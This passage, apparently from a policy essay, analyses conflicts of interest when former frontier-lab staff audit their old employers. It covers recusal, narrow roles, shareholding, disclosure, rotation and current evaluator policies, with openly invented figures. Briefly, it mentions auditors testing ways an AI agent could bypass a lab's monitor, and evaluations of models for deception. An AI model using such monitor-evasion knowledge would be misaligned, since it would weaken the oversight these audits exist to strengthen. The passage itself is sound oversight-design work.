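| Recuse them from their former employer | Loyalty, self-review, grievance | The audit loses knowledge specific to that lab | They still open the files, or coach colleagues |
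| Give them a narrow technical role under a lead without lab ties | Omitted or softened findings | The lead needs enough skill to challenge them | The lead signs whatever they write |
| Make them sell their shares | Self-interest | Tax, lost gains and sometimes a long delay | A relative holds the shares, or they buy into a company that owns part of the lab |
| Publish their ties | None directly, but readers can allow for bias | Loss of privacy | Vague wording |
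| Rotate auditors | Familiarity that grows during audits | Each newcomer has to learn the lab's systems | The old auditor keeps advising the new one |
| Have colleagues outside the engagement review the work | Softened findings, and some missed ones | Time, and more people who know the lab's secrets | The team leaves awkward evidence out of the file |

An evaluator will usually need more than one of these, because the same person can have several kinds of tie.

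### Exclusion and recusal

Charnock and colleagues think a blanket ban on people with prior connections to a frontier lab would probably be "both impractical and undesirable", because so few people have the relevant expertise. They expect "proportionate disclosure and management of conflicts" to matter more.

They are probably right that a ban is undesirable, since audits would lose everything former staff know about how labs make decisions. How practical a ban is depends on who adopts it. METR fills many of its technical jobs with PhD graduates and its own contractors, so a single evaluator could probably manage without former lab staff. A field-wide ban would be much harder to maintain, especially while six companies are trying to hire auditors by the end of December.

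A ban on hiring former lab staff would also remove less bias than it seems to. Auditors who have never worked at a lab may still hope to work at one, and may have friends there from university or effective altruism.

Recusal from audits of a former employer is less restrictive, since the person can still audit other labs. An evaluator with 27 technical staff can easily arrange this if only a few of them came from each lab. A specialist group of four with two former Anthropic employees would have to turn down audits of Anthropic or borrow people from elsewhere.

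Recused staff can still influence an audit through the colleagues who conduct it. Suppose an evaluator employs one former OpenAI employee and one former Anthropic employee, and each leads the audit of the other's old lab. Both are recused from auditing their own former employer, but each has a reason to be lenient in the hope that the other will be too. It would be better for someone without ties to either lab to lead at least one of the audits.

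Recusal also has to cover access to files, as the leaks from the American audit regulator to KPMG showed. The evaluator Apollo Research shares sensitive information with as few people as is practical and gives every new project its highest level of secrecy by default, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Apollo presents these controls as a security measure, but they could also keep a recused employee from seeing an audit's files.

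### A narrow role under an outside lead

Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving between labs and auditors in either direction, but they allow an exception because the field has so few experts. Where a long wait would be "prohibitively restrictive", recent lab employees could work on a larger audit as subcontractors "with a very specific technical remit", but not as lead auditors. They say anyone who departs from normal practice should justify and prominently disclose it. They don't define "recent", so an evaluator and its critics could easily disagree about someone who left 18 months ago.

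Under that arrangement, a former employee's loyalty can affect only the evidence they handle. For example, the lead might ask a former Anthropic engineer to list every way an AI agent's activity could bypass the company's monitor, test each one, and hand over all the results, including failed attempts. The lead would decide how serious each weakness was and write the report. The engineer wouldn't see the draft or discuss it with former colleagues.

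Brundage and colleagues describe how company mergers use "clean teams", whose members see confidential information but stay out of decisions where it could create a conflict of interest. They suggest the method for protecting a lab's secrets. It would also suit a former employee, who could examine the evidence without deciding what it means.

A narrow role doesn't solve self-review, so the lead should give the engineer a system that somebody else built.

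A bigger difficulty is that if former staff may only run technical tests, the audit accepts their bias but gives up much of the knowledge that justified hiring them. Outsiders can learn to attack a monitor, but they have more trouble learning how a lab makes its decisions.

One solution is for the former employee to brief the audit team before the audit begins. They would tell the team which records to request and whom to interview, and then stay away from the interviews. There would be no findings yet for them to soften. The former employee could still steer the team away from something embarrassing, so the team should draw up its own list of records before the briefing and request everything on both lists. The lab would also have to release the former employee from any confidentiality duty that covered the briefing.

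### Two insiders or a mixed pair

The choice of lead can change how many problems an audit finds. Suppose a lab has 100 serious problems, and anyone who learned the job there would miss 20 of them because the lab's way of thinking about risk leaves them out. A former employee of the lab finds 75 percent of the other 80, or 60 problems, while an outsider finds 35 percent of all 100.

If two auditors search independently, the chance that both miss a problem is one's chance of missing it multiplied by the other's. So the number of problems each pair finds is:

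two insiders = 80 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.25) = 75

insider and outsider = 80 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.65) + 20 × 0.35 = 67 + 7 = 74

The two pairs are almost equally good at finding problems. The pair of insiders finds more of the visible ones, and the mixed pair finds seven that the insiders could not have seen.

Now suppose that insiders report 80 percent of the problems they find, while an outsider leading the mixed pair reports 95 percent of what the pair finds. The two insiders would report 60 problems and the mixed pair about 70. If the insider led the mixed pair and reported 80 percent, the total would be 59. Two outsiders would find about 58 problems and report 55. In this example, replacing one insider with an outsider increases the number of problems reported only if the outsider leads the pair.

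The numbers are invented, so it matters which of them the result depends on. Changing one at a time gives these totals for problems reported:

| Change | Two insiders | Mixed pair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 70 |
| Insiders report 95 percent of what they find | 71 | 70 |
| The lab has no blind spots, so insiders can see all 100 problems | 75 | 80 |
| The outsider finds only 10 percent of the problems | 60 | 61 |
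| The outside lead defers to the insider and reports 80 percent | 60 | 59 |
| The insider hides a third of their finds from the lead | 60 | 58 |

The mixed pair still does better even if the lab has no blind spots or the outsider is a poor investigator. But it does worse if insiders report more than about 94 percent of what they find, if the outside lead reports less than about 81 percent, or if the insider hides more than about 28 percent of their findings from the lead.

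The calculation may be too generous to the outsider, who finds only 10 percent of the problems and would probably report well under 95 percent of those once the lab's engineers objected. The lead has to understand the evidence well enough to win an argument about it, but doesn't have to be the best investigator on the team.

Real auditors don't search independently. Two people from the same lab probably look in the same places, and if they found exactly the same problems, they would find 60 and report 48. Overlap reduces the mixed pair's results less. Even if the insider had already found every visible problem that the outsider found, the pair would find 67 and report 64. In this respect, assuming independent searches favours the two insiders.

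If the insider and outsider talk while they search, that can do more damage than overlap in what they find. If the outsider relied entirely on the insider's word and found nothing alone, the pair would have only the insider's 60 problems and would report 57 of them. The two should therefore search separately and write down what they find before comparing notes.

To compare a narrow role with recusal using the same numbers, suppose the evaluator recuses the insider and hires a former employee of a rival lab instead. This person finds half of the 80 visible problems and, having similar training, none of the other 20. Together with the outside lead, they would find 61 problems and report 58. The audit would get the same result with the insider if the insider hid a third of their finds. On these figures, using the insider is therefore better than recusal as long as loyalty reduces the insider's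 contribution by less than a third.

The loss associated with an old tie was larger among the SEC's accountants, at 41 to 50 percent. If the loss were as large for former lab staff, recusal would be the better choice.

### When the lead is only a front

A lead auditor without lab ties could put their name to an audit that a former lab employee carried out. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this would evade their rule, but they don't think the objection is decisive, because someone could act as a front under any conflict-of-interest rules. They suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, which they say has improved results in financial auditing.

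A signature should make a lead more careful, because it puts their reputation at risk. It helps less when the lead honestly believes the specialist, which will be the more likely problem on many audits.

It would help if the audit lead had to explain each main finding to a reviewer without the specialist in the room, but this tests only the findings that reached the report. A biased specialist does most harm by declaring something sound when it isn't, so the lead should also have someone recheck a sample of what the specialist cleared.

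Suppose the specialist examines 40 parts of a monitoring system and clears them all, although 10 have serious faults. The lead picks eight at random to be rechecked. There is a 92 percent chance that at least one of the eight is faulty, but the person rechecking them also has to recognise the fault. An outsider who recognises 35 percent of faults would catch at least one about 53 percent of the time. A former employee of a rival lab who recognises half of them would do so about 67 percent of the time. The specialist wouldn't know which eight the lead would pick, so even a moderate chance of discovery might make them more careful with all 40.

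Subcontracting opens another loophole. Brundage and colleagues imagine large professional services firms working with specialist AI evaluators, either in a consortium or through subcontracts with "flow-down" terms, which pass the main contract's obligations on to the subcontractor. If those terms leave out the conflict-of-interest rules, the rules may bind an accounting firm's partner who knows little about the lab, but not the former lab engineer who does the testing.

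### Selling shares and publishing ties

Brundage and colleagues recommend that a lead auditor hold no direct equity in the lab under audit and disclose any indirect conflicts. They would let other people on the audit hold equity if they disclose it, because many AI experts own lab stock and excluding them all could leave too few auditors.

Under this rule, a former employee with $10 million of a lab's stock could test that lab's monitor as a subcontractor, as long as they disclosed the stock. That seems too lenient, because the lead can correct the wording of a finding but can't make up for a test that the specialist chose not to run. A better rule would bar shareholders from any job where the lead couldn't detect an omission. They could still give the briefing, because the team has its own list to use if they leave something out.

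Owning part of a lab through a fund is less worrying. Brundage and colleagues note that many frontier labs are part of stock indices, so an auditor may own a little of one without choosing to. If a lab makes up 1 percent of a fund and its share price falls by 10 percent, an auditor with $1 million in the fund loses about $1,000, while someone with $10 million in the lab's own stock loses $1 million. A sensible limit would depend on how much the auditor could lose rather than on whether the holding is direct, because a large stake in a company that owns part of the lab can matter more than a few of the lab's own shares.

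If a lock-up or a private company's rules prevent a former employee from selling their shares in time, the evaluator can only keep that person off the audit or give them work that someone else can check.

Disclosure is comparatively cheap and quick. Charnock and colleagues cite an American rule for financial auditors as a precedent. Before accepting a client, and every year afterwards, a registered audit firm must describe in writing every relationship that might reasonably bear on its independence. It must also discuss the possible effects of these relationships and affirm that it is independent. Brundage and colleagues go further and suggest public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes.

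A useful entry in the register would give the person's former employer, dates and team, the systems they worked on, any equity they still hold, any agreement that limits what they can say, and what they did on this audit. Former colleagues and journalists could check most of these details, which would make a false entry risky. Readers learn nothing from a statement like "Some team members have previously worked in the AI industry", because it is true of almost any evaluator.

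Disclosing a tie doesn't remove the bias. A reader who learns that an auditor spent four years at the lab still can't tell how many findings the report omits as a result. Charnock and colleagues are therefore right to pair disclosing conflicts with managing them, but they don't specify how to manage a conflict that comes from a past job. The cooling-off period they discuss applies to evaluators who leave to join a lab they assessed, or one of its competitors.

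### Rotation and outside review

Rotation addresses the familiarity that embedded auditors develop on the job. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could rotate between successive reviews, but warn that newcomers would have to learn each lab's systems and that evaluators may not have enough people.

The time lost to replacing auditors seems acceptable in a long engagement. If each new auditor needed three weeks to get up to speed, as Rein did at Anthropic, replacing one auditor a year would take about 6 percent of that post's working time. The loss of deeper knowledge could matter more, but staggering the replacements would limit it. Charnock and colleagues note that the American nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at each plant. A lab with two embedded auditors could replace one every six months, so one of them would always know the systems.

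Rotation can also make it more tempting to use former employees. They learn a lab's systems fastest, so an evaluator short of time might well send them in as replacements. The new auditor would then have much older friendships at the lab than the previous one, who had formed theirs over a year.

If an evaluator has too few people to rotate, Charnock and colleagues suggest that others at the evaluator who aren't embedded at the lab periodically review the findings. Because these reviewers don't work alongside the lab's staff, they can more easily ask why a serious finding became a minor one between drafts. But they still have the same employer as the embedded team, and that employer may want to keep its access to the lab.

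Reviewers need the list of tests, the raw results and every finding the audit team dropped, with the reason for dropping it, because the finished report alone doesn't show what the team left out. Labs may resist because this exposes their secrets to more people, so the agreement with the lab should name the reviewers at the start and give them the same access to the evidence as the team.

A reviewer from another organisation would be more independent of the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that inspects audit firms. The nonprofit could examine the quality of audits and revoke an auditor's accreditation. It could also compare audits that former lab staff worked on with other audits, if the evaluators kept good enough records. But it would need experts too, and would probably hire some of them from the labs.

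### What evaluators' own rules cover

Existing rules for evaluators deal mostly with money. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, which Brundage and colleagues call the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation. They report that it requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and forbids payment that depends on the result. A past job at the lab could reasonably count as a potential conflict, but financial dependence is the only example they mention.

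The forum has also set minimum conditions for embedded assessments. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose and manage relevant conflicts, and avoid significant commercial ties to the lab or rewards that depend on the outcome. Here too, much depends on who decides which conflicts are relevant.

In the summary of its conflict-of-interest policy, METR commits to mitigating conflicts where possible and disclosing any that remain when it reports on companies. The summary, which introduces a longer policy, has no specific rule for former lab employees. If METR decided that recusing Benton had resolved the conflict from his ties to Anthropic, the summary wouldn't require METR to mention those ties in a report on Anthropic. A list of every conflict and what METR did about it would serve readers better, because they might disagree that a conflict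 had been resolved.

Apollo Research recuses anyone "considered to have a financial interest" in an organisation from evaluating it. This is stricter than what Brundage and colleagues propose, since it applies to everyone and not only to the lead. But the published rule covers only financial interests. A researcher who had sold all their OpenAI stock could evaluate OpenAI days after leaving it. The rule also wouldn't exclude someone married to a member of the company's board, unless Apollo counted the spouse's finances. Apollo says it has published only some details of its policy, so its internal rules may go further.

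OpenAI's new programme for embedded evaluators gives the lab a say in who takes part. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that the company signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, and argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports the same complaint from many AI safety researchers. Limited access makes former OpenAI staff more valuable to the evaluators.

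*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, in which Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine how OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI must review and approve each of the embedded staff, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The announcement doesn't mention past employment, so it's unclear whether a former OpenAI employee could join the team.

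A lab has good reasons to vet people who will see its unreleased models. But screening for conflicts of interest could remove its hostile former staff and leave the friendly ones, even if each rejection were reasonable in itself. For example, OpenAI might well reject someone it had dismissed, but it would be less likely to reject a former employee for favoring the company.

Transluce has promised to report what access it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. Its announcement includes no similar promise about rejected staff. Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo explain the conditions and limitations of its work in public. If that right extends to staffing, Apollo could say how many people OpenAI rejected and why, without naming them.

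Evaluators may also have friends among the people who oversee the lab. Under Transluce's terms, a dispute that OpenAI's executives don't settle can go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings. Christiano, who helped start METR's forerunner, recently joined that board. METR is one of the four assessors, and if it has agreed to similar terms, it should disclose in its report whether he sits on the committee and whether he would take part in decisions about METR's work.
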